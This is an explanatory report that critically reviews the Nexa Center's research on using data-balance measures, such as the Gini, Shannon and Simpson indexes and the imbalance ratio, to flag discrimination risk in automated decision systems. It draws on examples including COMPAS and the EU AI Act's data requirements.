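# The Nexa Center's research on data bias and discrimination in automated decisions

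## The research group and its proposal to treat imbalanced data as a risk

The Nexa Center for Internet & Society is a research center at the Politecnico di Torino, a technical university in Turin, Italy. Several of its members, with colleagues in the university's Department of Control and Computer Engineering, study how flaws in data can lead software to treat some groups worse than others. Their main proposal is that anyone who builds, buys or inspects a system that makes decisions about people should measure how evenly its data cover the groups concerned and treat a low score as a warning that the decisions may be unfair.

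The Nexa Center says it was founded in November 2006 and grew out of an informal group with expertise in technology, law and economics, formed in Turin in 2003. The center lists Juan Carlos De Martin as co-founder and faculty co-director. Antonio Vetrò, who has written or co-written most of the work described here, is an associate professor in the department and holds two fellowships at the center. Marco Torchiano, of the same department, is among the returning faculty fellows that the Nexa Center (2026) announced in July. Marco Rondina, a doctoral student and a member of the center, writes on his personal page that he works with professors De Martin and Vetrò.

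Mariachiara Mecati's tie is to the department, through a doctorate completed under Torchiano and Vetrò with *A Study on Data Imbalance* (Mecati, 2023). The Nexa Center helped run the project behind it from November 2019 to January 2023, but its project page describes Mecati only as a PhD student and mentions no fellowship.

### Systems, groups and uneven data

In *Imbalanced data as risk factor of discriminating automated decisions*, Vetrò (2021) borrows the definition of an automated decision-making (ADM) system from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates such systems. The definition covers the model for reaching decisions, the code that runs the model, the data that go into it, and the political and economic setting in which somebody procures and uses the system. The system may make decisions alone or only recommend them.

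The law forbids discrimination based on certain personal characteristics, called protected attributes. The group takes its list from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, race, colour, genetic features, ethnic or social origin, religion or belief, political or other opinions, language, property, birth and membership of a national minority.

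Data imbalance is an unequal distribution of records among the classes of an attribute, for example far more men than women. Poor data collection sometimes causes it. Vetrò cites research on the US patient data used to train diagnostic algorithms in six clinical disciplines. Most of the data came from three areas, and most states had supplied none. Every state has patients, so a better sample was possible.

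In other cases, the data are uneven because they reflect inequalities in society. In 2014, Amazon began developing software to rate job candidates using word patterns from ten years of CVs. Most of those CVs came from men, since men hold most jobs in the technology sector. The software systematically marked down women's profiles, and Amazon abandoned it in 2017 after several attempts to fix it technically. Collecting data more diligently would not have helped much, because the women whose records were missing had never had the jobs.

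### Three criteria of fairness

The claim that imbalance leads to unfair decisions requires a definition of unfairness, and computer scientists commonly use three criteria. In the notation used here, R = 1 means a positive decision, such as granting a loan, Y = 1 means that the person would repay it, and A is the person's group.

- Independence: all groups receive the positive decision at the same rate.
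  P(R=1 | A=a) = P(R=1 | A=b)
- Separation: all groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.
  P(R=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(R=1 | Y=1, A=b) and P(R=1 | Y=0, A=a) = P(R=1 | Y=0, A=b)
- Sufficiency: a given decision is equally often right for all groups.
  P(Y=1 | R=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 | R=1, A=b) and P(Y=0 | R=0, A=a) = P(Y=0 | R=0, A=b)

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group a and 20 in group b would repay. In both groups, the bank's software approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

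| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Approvals that prove right | 80% | 50% |
| Rejections that prove right | 80% | 94% |

Separation holds exactly. Independence fails because group b gets fewer loans, and sufficiency fails because half of group b's loans default, compared with a fifth of group a's.

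No adjustment removes the conflict while the groups repay at different rates. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The approval rate is tp + f(1 − p). If t and f are the same in both groups and p is not, the approval rates can match only when t = f, in which case approval is unrelated to who repays. The share of approvals that prove right is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), which rises with p as long as t and f are above zero. Separation and sufficiency therefore hold together only if the software makes no mistakes. Independence and sufficiency cannot hold together, because equal approval rates and equally reliable decisions would require both groups to contain the same share of people who would repay.

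In *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk*, Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati (2021) concluded from the already known general impossibility that no universally acceptable notion of fairness can exist, since judging whether an impact is fair involves politics, economics and culture. They propose examining the inputs of ADM systems, whereas most research had examined the outputs. They still face the dispute over fairness, because testing whether low balance predicts unfairness requires them to choose a measure of unfairness, and the answer may depend on that choice. Their tests in the study use independence and separation and leave sufficiency for later work.

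### From data quality to risk assessment

The proposal combines two sets of international standards. Elena Beretta, Vetrò, Bruno Lepri and De Martin proposed a forerunner in 2019, a scheme for labels that would warn users about a dataset's social risks, a little like nutrition labels on food. In the 2021 article, Vetrò credits Eleonora Bassi and Giovanni Battista Gallus, both now Nexa fellows, with inspiring the move to risk management.

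The proposal takes its approach to measurement from the ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE, which divides the quality of software and data into characteristics and attaches measures to each. Completeness of data, for example, can be measured by dividing the number of filled-in fields in a record by the total number of fields. The series also includes a principle of propagation, a more detailed form of the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Under this principle, the quality of data affects the quality of the software product, which affects how well the system serves its users.

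One of these standards, ISO/IEC 25012:2008, recognises 15 characteristics of data quality. In *Integrating SQuaRE data quality model with ISO 31000 risk management*, Simonetta, Vetrò and colleagues (2021) count five that depend on the data alone, three that depend on the computer system holding the data, and seven that depend on both. Balance is not among the 15. The group proposes to add it as an "inherent" characteristic, meaning that anybody can compute it from the data alone. They argue that the propagation principle would then apply to balance too, so imbalanced data will tend to produce imbalanced decisions.

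The group follows the procedure in ISO 31000:2018, a general standard on managing risk. The standard divides risk assessment into three phases, which the group applies to imbalanced data as follows.

1. Identification. The risk is that an ADM system discriminates against people on one of the Article 21 grounds, in a matter that affects their rights or freedoms.
2. Analysis. An analyst computes balance measures for each protected attribute. These are indexes that run from 0, when all records fall in one class, to 1, when all classes are equally frequent.
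3. Evaluation. People decide whether the result calls for action, given the algorithm in use, the social context, the severity of the possible harm and the law of the field.

The 2021 papers develop the analysis but cover the evaluation in much less detail. Vetrò calls this a structural but temporary limitation, as the proposal did not yet have tested thresholds or rules for which action each score should trigger.

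An example in the same article shows how much the evaluators would have to decide. It uses records from COMPAS, software that estimates for US judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica had published the records after finding that black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Vetrò computed three indexes for ethnicity, sex and age, and they disagreed about which attribute was most worrying. The Simpson index was lowest, and so most worrying, for ethnicity (0.31, against 0.45 for sex and 0.69 for age), while the Gini index was lowest for sex (0.61, against 0.73 for ethnicity and 0.87 for age). Vetrò preferred the Simpson index in this case because the known harm concerned ethnicity, but conceded that this was a judgement after the fact. An analyst with a new dataset could not choose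 an index this way, because no harm would be known yet.

Checking balance one attribute at a time can also miss combinations of attributes that are absent from the data. A dataset might have equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of young and old people, but contain only young women and old men. Simonetta and colleagues therefore add a measure of completeness, which divides the number of combinations of classes that occur in the data by the number that could occur. The dataset in this example would score 2 out of 4.

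### Why a risk factor and not a repair

Since the early 2000s, engineers have had methods for rebalancing data by duplicating records from the rare class, discarding records from the common one, or generating artificial records. Vetrò argues against using the balance measure to trigger such a step automatically, because that would hand the problem to "yet another algorithm". Treating imbalance as a risk lets people consider the case and leaves the final responsibility with them. Vetrò and colleagues also think an automatic correction would be very unlikely to succeed, because the problem is social as well as technical.

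The group has not been entirely consistent on this point. In a workflow that Simonetta and colleagues, including Vetrò and Torchiano, published in December 2021, the analyst measures balance on the training data and fairness on the test results. If the unfairness exceeds the permitted level, the analyst should add synthetic records to the dataset. This is a technical fix, although people choose the threshold. Yet the paper concludes that technical adjustments are not enough and that other kinds of action should accompany them. The two positions are compatible if rebalancing is read as one option under evaluation, but the flowchart presents it as the only remedy.

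### Does imbalance cause discrimination?

The argument is weak where it moves from "data quality affects output" to "imbalance causes discrimination". The propagation principle is plausible for errors, since a credit score computed from the wrong income will be wrong. But an imbalanced dataset may contain no errors and may represent the population exactly. The principle therefore cannot be extended to imbalance by analogy alone, and the claim that imbalance causes discrimination needs a mechanism or evidence.

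Scarcity is the one credible mechanism by which imbalanced data could make decisions less accurate for some groups. Vetrò illustrates it with an invented example of software that predicts when a machine part will break. Supplier A sells millions of the parts each year, and supplier C sells fewer than a thousand. A model trained on the sales history will probably predict breakages better for A's parts than for C's. If the data described people instead of parts, the rare group would get less accurate decisions.

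A shortage of data about a group explains only some discrimination, though. If a company received applications from 500 men and 500 women and hired 400 of the men and 100 of the women, its records would be perfectly balanced by sex, but a model trained on them would probably learn to prefer men. If it instead received applications from 900 men and 100 women and hired half of each group for the same reasons, the imbalance ratio, which divides the frequency of the rarest class by that of the most common, would be a poor 0.11. Yet the records would contain no gap in hiring rates for a model to copy. Balance measures compare how many people are in each group, not how those people were treated.

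For this reason, some of the group's own examples fit the thesis only loosely. Vetrò cites a commercial system that selected US patients for intensive care programmes and favoured white patients over equally sick black patients. By Vetrò's own account, the risk score tracked the expected cost of treatment more than health, and cost correlated with patients' wealth. The fault lay in what the developers chose to predict, so adding records of black patients would not have fixed it.

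COMPAS is a harder case for the thesis than the group allows. Vetrò writes that the major cause of the racial disparity was the larger number of black defendants in the dataset, 51% against 34% white. The article does not test this claim, and there are three reasons to doubt it. The records describe people whom COMPAS had scored in one Florida county, so they do not reveal the balance of the data from which its makers built it. Black defendants were the largest group, and on the scarcity account they should have had the most accurate scores. And the groups differed in their recorded rates of reoffending: from the percentages in the article, about 52% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. With rates that far apart, a high-or-low rating that was equally reliable for both groups would have produced unequal error rates however many records each group had. (Those rates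 may themselves reflect unequal policing, which a count of records would not reveal either.)

Vetrò and colleagues write that when a dataset already included scores, they did not know what model had produced them, and confounding factors may explain part of the relationship they observed. They still call imbalance a widely recognised factor in COMPAS.

A more modest claim remains, and it is what "risk factor" strictly means. A warning about low balance is useful if low balance and unfair output occur together often enough. Rebalancing works as a remedy only if the low balance is causing the unfairness. Both conditions have to be tested with data, since the standards cannot establish either.

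### What law and standards now require

The European Commission had only just proposed a law on AI when the group published in 2021. In both journal articles, the group left the draft aside because years of negotiation lay ahead, and argued more generally that balance measures would suit the EU's risk-based approach to regulation. The AI Act that followed regulates data, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. For high-risk systems, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

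Article 10 does not mention balance, which is different from representativeness. If 95% of a country's prisoners are men, a representative dataset of prisoners has an imbalance ratio of about 0.05. Resampling it to include equal numbers of men and women would raise the ratio to 1 but make the data unrepresentative. A provider could use balance measures in the examination for bias, but a low score would not by itself show a breach.

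Measuring balance by ethnicity also requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds a new Article 4a that allows providers to process such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The permission now extends beyond high-risk systems.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the standalone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to the amending law, is that technical standards were prepared late.

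In November 2024, ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 5259-2, an international standard on data quality for analytics and machine learning (ISO/IEC, 2024). Its table of contents lists balance among nine "additional" characteristics, with a separate entry for representativeness, and an annex compares the standard's characteristics with those in the older ISO/IEC 25012. The standard therefore closes the gap that the group pointed out in 2021, at least for machine learning. It became a European standard in 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

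There is no public evidence that the Turin researchers contributed to ISO/IEC 5259-2. Vetrò belongs to an ISO/IEC working group on software quality, according to the Politecnico di Torino, but that group is part of subcommittee SC 7, and a different subcommittee, SC 42, prepared the standard. According to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-2*, the pre-draft stage began in January 2021, months before the two journal articles and the workshop paper came out. The standard's foreword names no individual researchers. Some of the Turin researchers may still have contributed through national delegations or earlier papers.

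A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is still writing the standards that will matter most for Article 10. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who convenes the relevant working group, treats the "sufficiently representative" paragraph as part of the group's brief. Once the Official Journal lists one of these standards, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. ISO/IEC 5259-2 has already been adopted as a European standard, but adoption alone does not confer that presumption. It remains open whether the European standards on bias will call for providers to measure balance.

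## Analyses of existing datasets

Before the Turin researchers settled on balance measures, they tried other ways of labelling a dataset's risks. In *Ethical and Socially-Aware Data Labels* (2019), Beretta, Vetrò and colleagues proposed a label covering the uneven representation of groups, the correlations between protected attributes and the outcome, and the standard ISO measures of data quality. They tested it on the 2005 records of credit card clients in Taiwan. The records scored perfectly on all five quality measures the researchers could compute, yet people aged 25 to 40 dominated the data, and payment defaults correlated with education and sex. The researchers advised caution with age, which they judged the most uneven attribute.

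Mecati, Cannavò and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying risks in datasets for automated decision–making*, replaced this judgement by eye with two indexes, Gini and Shannon. On the same credit card data, age now came out as the most balanced attribute by the Gini index, at 0.98, because age in years has dozens of classes, many of them similar in size. They recommended merging such classes into broader bands. They also compared error rates between groups, but only for one low-scoring attribute in each of two datasets. True positive rates differed by 8 percentage points between marital statuses in the credit card data and by 23 points between ethnic groups in the COMPAS records. They did not make the same comparison for well-balanced attributes, so the results could not show whether low balance went with larger gaps.

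A third method looked at how each group fared. Beretta, Lepri and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting discriminatory risk through data annotation based on Bayesian inferences*, described a dataset with four modules:

- Dependence: how strongly ethnicity and the outcome are associated.
- Diverseness: the share of each ethnic group and of each outcome.
- Inclusiveness: the share of each combination of group and outcome.
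- Training likelihood: the outcome rates within each group, and the ethnic make-up of each outcome.

Despite the name, the method involves little inference. Bayes' theorem only converts one set of percentages into another, and an analyst could count all of them directly. The association between ethnicity and outcome was small or very small in all three datasets that the researchers tried. The fourth module was more informative: in US census data, 25% of white people and 12% of black people earned more than $50,000. It also produced a meaningless result. In a survey of drug use, 100% of the people classed as "Black/Asian" had used cannabis, but there were only three of them. (The published shares for inclusiveness are wrong. For COMPAS they add up to 0.62, apparently because the researchers divided the counts by 10,000 instead of by the 6,172 people in the data.)

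This annotation can reveal the gap in outcomes that balance measures miss. In their largest study of existing datasets, published in *Government Information Quarterly* in 2021, the Nexa researchers examined whether the sizes of the groups in a dataset, without their outcomes, are enough to warn of unfair decisions.

### Four balance measures

In the 2021 study, Vetrò and colleagues compared four indexes. For an attribute with m classes, f is the share of records in a class and Σ is the sum over all classes.

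- Gini index: G = m/(m − 1) × (1 − Σf²)
- Shannon index: S = −(1/ln m) × Σ(f ln f)
- Simpson index: D = 1/(m − 1) × (1/Σf² − 1)
- Imbalance ratio: IR = smallest f / largest f

If f is each class's share of the records, Σf² is the chance that two records drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same class. The Gini index rescales the chance that they belong to different classes. The Simpson index uses 1/Σf², the effective number of classes. The Shannon index measures how hard it is to guess the class of a random record.

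For three classes with shares of 9/15, 5/15 and 1/15, Σf² is 0.36 + 0.111 + 0.004 = 0.476. The Gini index is 1.5 × 0.524 = 0.79, the Simpson index is 0.5 × (2.10 − 1) = 0.55, the Shannon index is 0.78, and the imbalance ratio is 1/9, or 0.11. Vetrò and colleagues treated any value below 33% as imbalanced, so only the imbalance ratio would indicate imbalance here.

When an attribute has two classes, the share of one class determines all four indexes, and they always rank datasets in the same order. The Gini and Simpson indexes give the same order whenever the number of classes is the same, because both depend only on that number (m) and the sum of the squared class shares (Σf²). They could rank ethnicity and sex differently in COMPAS because ethnicity has six classes in the data and sex has two.

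To check the indexes against human judgement, Vetrò and colleagues invented 24 distributions (two of them identical), with between two and eight classes. They discussed each one until they agreed to call it imbalanced, uncertain or balanced. They counted an index as right if it was below 33% for an imbalanced distribution, above 67% for a balanced one, or in between for an uncertain one. The imbalance ratio was right 88% of the time, the Simpson index 67%, and the Gini and Shannon indexes 58%. Half of the distributions were so clear-cut that every index classified them correctly.

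The authors concede that these scores depend heavily on their own judgements and on the distributions they chose. The scores depend just as much on the cut-offs. If an index only had to separate the 12 distributions that the authors called imbalanced from the other 12, the Shannon index would make no errors with a cut-off of 0.84, whereas the imbalance ratio would give three false alarms with its cut-off of 0.33. The 0.84 cut-off was chosen in hindsight, but it shows that the Shannon index ranked the distributions as the authors wanted.

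The authors suggest testing the Gini and Shannon indexes with lower thresholds to avoid missing cases of imbalance. But a warning occurs when the index is below the threshold, so catching more cases requires higher thresholds.

The imbalance ratio has a different weakness. It falls to zero if a single class is empty. The authors judged a distribution with seven equal classes and an empty eighth to be balanced, and its values on the other indexes were between 0.86 and 0.98.

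### The test on six datasets

The main test used 30 rows of data, each for one protected attribute in one dataset. The datasets covered COMPAS, juvenile offenders in Catalonia, credit card clients in Taiwan, German bank loans, incomes in the US census, and pupils at two Portuguese schools. The pupils' results in mathematics and Portuguese counted separately and made up 12 of the 30 rows.

COMPAS and the Catalan data already included risk scores. For these, the researchers chose a score above which a person counted as high-risk, then measured balance and unfairness on all the records. For the other datasets, they trained a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on a random 70% of the records. They measured balance on that portion and unfairness on the remaining 30%.

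The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of positive decisions (for independence), or in the true or false positive rate (for separation). With more than two groups, they averaged the differences over all pairs. They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between balance and unfairness. A value of −1 would mean that unfairness always falls as balance rises, and 0 would mean no consistent tendency.

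| Balance measure | Independence | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| Shannon | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| Simpson | −0.44 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Imbalance ratio | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.29 |

The imbalance ratio did best on every criterion, and all four indexes did worst on false positive rates. Sex in the credit card data fits the thesis, with an imbalance ratio of 0.65 and differences of 0.01 or 0.02. Age in COMPAS does not fit, because its ratio of 0.36 is above the warning threshold but the differences were between 0.21 and 0.28. A shortage of records cannot easily explain these differences, since each of the three age bands held at least a fifth of the data. A likelier reason is that COMPAS gives young people higher scores. ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher score, even after controlling for criminal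 history and later rearrest.

(The published table also appears to swap two figures for sex in COMPAS. It gives an imbalance ratio of 0.05 and an independence gap of 0.23, but the data were 81% male and 19% female, which makes the ratio 0.23. Exchanging the two figures reproduces the published correlation of −0.51, so the slip seems to affect only the table.)

Vetrò and colleagues recommend the imbalance ratio except where some classes are empty or nearly so. They suggest using the Simpson index alongside the ratio for a preliminary check, because empty classes affect the index less. The ratio rounds to zero for eight of the 30 attributes, so some of the evidence in its favour comes from cases in which they advise against relying on it.

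### What the correlations reflect

The 33% warning line divided the attributes very unevenly. The imbalance ratio was below the line for 23 of the 30 attributes. Six of the other seven had only two classes, and the seventh was age in COMPAS. The Gini index was below the line for three attributes and the Shannon index for two. The paper calls the Shannon index "excellent" at separating fair from unfair true positive rates, based on a comparison of two attributes with 28.

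The number of classes also contributes to the correlations. Nine attributes had two classes, and seven of these were sex. The two-class attributes tended to have high imbalance ratios and small differences between groups, while attributes with many classes tended to have low ratios and large differences. Splitting the published imbalance ratios into these two sets, after correcting the swapped figures, gives different results.

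| Correlation with the imbalance ratio | All 30 attributes | 9 with two classes | 21 with more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.10 |
| True positive rates | −0.67 | −0.69 | −0.46 |
| False positive rates | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.38 |

Among attributes with more than two classes, the correlation for independence almost disappears, and the one for false positive rates has the opposite sign from what the thesis predicts. The correlation for true positive rates holds up best. The two-class attributes behave as predicted, but nine cases are too few to establish much.

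Chance could account for part of what remains. An attribute with many classes usually has some very small ones, which lower the imbalance ratio and whose rates vary widely by chance. The unfairness measure ignores the direction of a difference, so this variation raises the measure instead of cancelling out. If a model approved people at random with a probability of one half, the approval rate of a group of four would still differ from that of a very large group by 0.19 on average. The study also gives every pair of classes equal weight, however small the classes are. For country of origin in the Catalan data, which has 35 classes, it averages 595 differences.

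The result for foreign workers in the German loan data, one of the study's examples of a good fit, is based on very few people. The imbalance ratio was 0.04, and the difference in true positive rates was 0.53, the largest in the study. But the smaller class made up only about 4% of the 1,000 borrowers, so the test portion would have contained roughly a dozen of them or fewer. The gap may be real, but the study gives no margin of error.

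Fairness measures can also respond to the make-up of the data for purely mathematical reasons. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) examines six measures without using any particular dataset. Comparisons of true positive rates were more sensitive to the ratio of positive to negative outcomes than comparisons of overall accuracy were. That ratio varied across the six datasets and could have affected the results, although it is distinct from the balance between social groups.

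A further problem is that nine of the 30 rows do not test training data at all. The COMPAS and Catalan records both describe people whom a tool had already scored. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), COMPAS dates from 1998, and its makers took the comparison group for its scores from more than 30,000 assessments across the US in 2004 and 2005. The defendants in ProPublica's data received their scores in 2013 and 2014, too late to have influenced how the makers built the tool.

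### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is the best-known example in the group's papers, and it shows how easily a problem with another cause can be attributed to balance. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
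|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Not rearrested, but rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested, but rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |

Vetrò and colleagues attribute the disparity to the number of records about black defendants. They also mention the larger number of black reoffenders, but they give it as a count, not a rate. Mecati and colleagues credit ProPublica with finding that imbalanced data were one cause, but ProPublica's account of its method does not include this explanation.

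The maker of COMPAS gave a different one. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the reporters had used statistics that ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the mathematics behind this objection. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

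FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If high-risk ratings were right 61% of the time in both groups and COMPAS missed 37% of reoffenders in both, which are roughly its overall figures, the actual rearrest rates would still produce a false positive rate of 43% for black defendants and 26% for white ones. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would remain. The formula does not include the number of people in each group.

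The figures also do not fit the scarcity explanation. Based on ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants, so its ratings were slightly less accurate for black defendants, the larger group.

The rearrest rates explain much of the disparity but do not make it harmless. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer sentence. If the difference were 12 months, black defendants who were never rearrested would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who were never rearrested. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) notes that COMPAS rated black defendants higher-risk more often than they reoffended, and white defendants less often. This disparity also follows from similar predictive values combined with different rates of reoffending. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely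 to get a higher score after controlling for age, sex, criminal history and later rearrest. None of these findings points to the number of records as a cause.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds an error in the way the reporters assembled the two-year file. The error raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes how often the ratings are right but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity at the centre of the dispute remains.

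### Limits of the 2021 study

Vetrò and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. They call for more judges and more invented distributions, for tests of other thresholds, and for balance measures that can handle continuous data such as income. They also note that they trained only logistic regression models, which assume a linear relationship between the inputs and the log-odds of the outcome. Other algorithms might pass on imbalance differently.

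More datasets of the same kind would not be enough to settle whether imbalance matters, because sex and country of origin differ in far more than balance, including the number of classes and the history of how people were treated. Isolating the effect of balance requires changing the proportions of one attribute within one dataset. When the group later did this, the correlations were weaker.

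## Experiments that change the balance of the data

The Turin researchers used mutated datasets to isolate the effect of balance. A mutated dataset is a copy of a real one, resampled so that a protected attribute has a chosen degree of balance. A computer can produce thousands of these copies, such as versions of the same bank's records with different shares of women.

### Making a mutated dataset

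For an attribute with two classes, the researchers set the probability that each record in the copy comes from the rarer class. A probability of 0.5 makes the classes equal in size, while at 0.01, about one record in a hundred comes from the rarer class. The copy has as many rows as the original, so some records appear more than once and others drop out.

For attributes with more classes, they used SMOTE, a method that enlarges a class by generating artificial records similar to the real ones. They aimed for five distributions, shown here for 30,000 records in six classes:

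- Balance: 5,000 records in every class.
- Quasi Balance: 5,500 in half of the classes and 4,500 in the others.
- One Off: one empty class and 6,000 records in each of the others.
- Half High: 9,000 in half of the classes and 1,000 in the others.
- Power 2: each class twice the size of the one before, from about 480 to 15,200.

They repeated each resampling with many random seeds, which determine the records the program draws. As before, they measured balance on the 70% of each copy used to train a model and unfairness on the other 30%.

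The researchers write that the other variables keep their distribution, but this can be true only within each class. If women default less often than men, a copy with more women contains fewer defaults. Changing the balance then also changes the ratio of positive to negative outcomes, which can by itself affect fairness measures.

### Education and sex

In *Detecting Discrimination Risk in Automated Decision-Making Systems with Balance Measures* (2021), Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano applied the method to education in the Taiwanese credit card data. They used 100 seeds, and for each unequal distribution they tried six ways of assigning the sizes to the classes. This gave 2,500 measurements for each index.

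The correlations between balance and unfairness were all negative, as the thesis predicts, but they ranged only from −0.02 to −0.10. Even at −0.10, balance accounts for about 1% of the variation in the rankings. Average unfairness barely differed between the five distributions, but its spread grew with imbalance, and differences in true positive rates reached 23 percentage points in some of the least balanced copies. Mecati and colleagues nevertheless concluded that balance can identify the risk of unfair output, noting that nearly all the correlations were statistically significant. With 2,500 measurements, however, even a correlation of −0.04 is significant.

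In the companion study *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022) produced 4,500 copies of five datasets, varying the proportions of men and women. Unfairness tended to rise when balance was very low. They proposed tentative warning levels of 0.5 for the Shannon index, 0.4 for Gini, 0.3 for Simpson and 0.15 for the imbalance ratio. With two classes, balance falls below these levels when the minority makes up less than 11% to 13% of the data, depending on the measure.

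The effect depended heavily on the size of the dataset. The credit card and US census data, with at least 30,000 records each, showed little unfairness even at extreme imbalance. The larger effects came from the German loan data and the two datasets on Portuguese pupils, which have between 395 and 1,000 records each. A balance index doesn't reflect this difference, because a 1% minority gets the same score whether it consists of four pupils or 326 adults.

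### Setting thresholds for balance and unfairness

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data* (2022), Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues tried to use balance as a warning of unfairness. They looked for a balance threshold s and an unfairness threshold f such that a dataset with balance above s would probably produce unfairness below f.

The researchers used seven datasets in eight prediction tasks. Five of the tasks used the credit card, German loan, census and school data (mathematics and Portuguese counted separately). Two more used a survey of drug use, one to predict cannabis use from personality and the other to predict impulsiveness from drug use. The eighth was to predict heart disease. In each task they varied the balance of sex and of one attribute with more classes, such as education or ethnicity. They trained four kinds of model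 on every copy of the data: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and k-nearest neighbours. With 50 random seeds, they ran 14,400 classifications for sex and 27,200 for the other attributes.

Correlations were strongest for sex, at −0.34 to −0.41 for differences in true positive rates and in how often positive decisions proved right. For false positive rates and the reliability of negative decisions they were between −0.06 and −0.12, and for independence about 0.01. For attributes with more classes, they ran from −0.05 to 0.13, and the highest values, for independence, had the opposite sign from the one the thesis predicts. (The paper calls every correlation significant, which cannot be right for the smallest: with 14,400 cases, 0.01 is well within chance.)

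The researchers set the thresholds separately for each combination of index, unfairness measure, algorithm and type of attribute, 160 in all:

1. They looked at how unfairness was distributed across the copies and chose five candidate positions for f, mostly between the minimum and the mean.
2. For each f, they found the copy whose unfairness was closest to it and took that copy's balance as s. Some candidates averaged two such points.
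3. They kept the pair of thresholds with the highest accuracy.
4. They resampled the same datasets with new seeds and checked how often balance below s went with unfairness above f.

The second step makes s unstable. If balance and unfairness are almost unrelated, the balance of the copy nearest to f is close to arbitrary. In the tables of Mecati's thesis, the Gini threshold for sex ranges from 0.38 to 0.9999, depending on the algorithm and the unfairness measure. At 0.9999, a dataset with 51% men and 49% women would trigger a warning. The fourth step is also a weak test. Its "new" data contain the same people in different proportions, so it cannot show whether a threshold would work on another bank's customers.

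### How useful the warnings were

Mecati and colleagues reported these approximate averages:

| Measure | Meaning | Sex | More classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Datasets classified correctly | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Precision | Warnings that proved right | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | Datasets above f that got a warning | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | Datasets below f that got no warning | 0.30 | 0.35 |

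The precision is only slightly higher than the share of datasets that exceeded f. The averages for sex are consistent with one another if that share was about 84%. Out of 1,000 datasets, 840 would then be above f, and 630 of these would get a warning, as would 112 of the 160 below f. Of the 742 warnings, 85% would be correct. The same calculation for attributes with more classes puts the share above f at about 81%. Flagging every dataset without measuring anything would therefore have been right more than 80% of the time, compared with 70% and 55% for the thresholds.

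This is a rough calculation from averages that the researchers read off charts. The individual rows in Mecati's thesis give a lower share above f, about 76% for both types of attribute, but the accuracies in those rows average only 67% and 56%. Flagging everything would still have done better in about nine-tenths of the 160 combinations.

The choice of f largely explains this. In 68 of the 80 combinations for sex, the value chosen for f was at or below the first quartile of unfairness, so about three-quarters or more of the copies necessarily exceeded it. The limits were also strict, often between 2 and 5 percentage points. When most datasets exceed f, choosing thresholds by accuracy favours thresholds that flag nearly everything. The highest accuracy in the thesis, 85%, came from the Gini threshold of 0.9999 and the equivalent thresholds on the other indexes.

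A better test of a warning is whether unfair datasets get it more often than fair ones. For sex, the reported averages imply that 75% of the datasets above f got a warning, as did 70% of those below it. For attributes with more classes, the figures are 60% and 65%, so fair datasets got warnings more often. In the thesis tables, unfair datasets got warnings more often for sex, by about 8 percentage points, and less often for the other attributes, by about 2. The thresholds worked moderately well in a few cases. For random forests and false positive rates by sex, f was almost 8 points, fewer than half of the copies exceeded it, and a Gini threshold of 0.55 classified 61% of the copies correctly.

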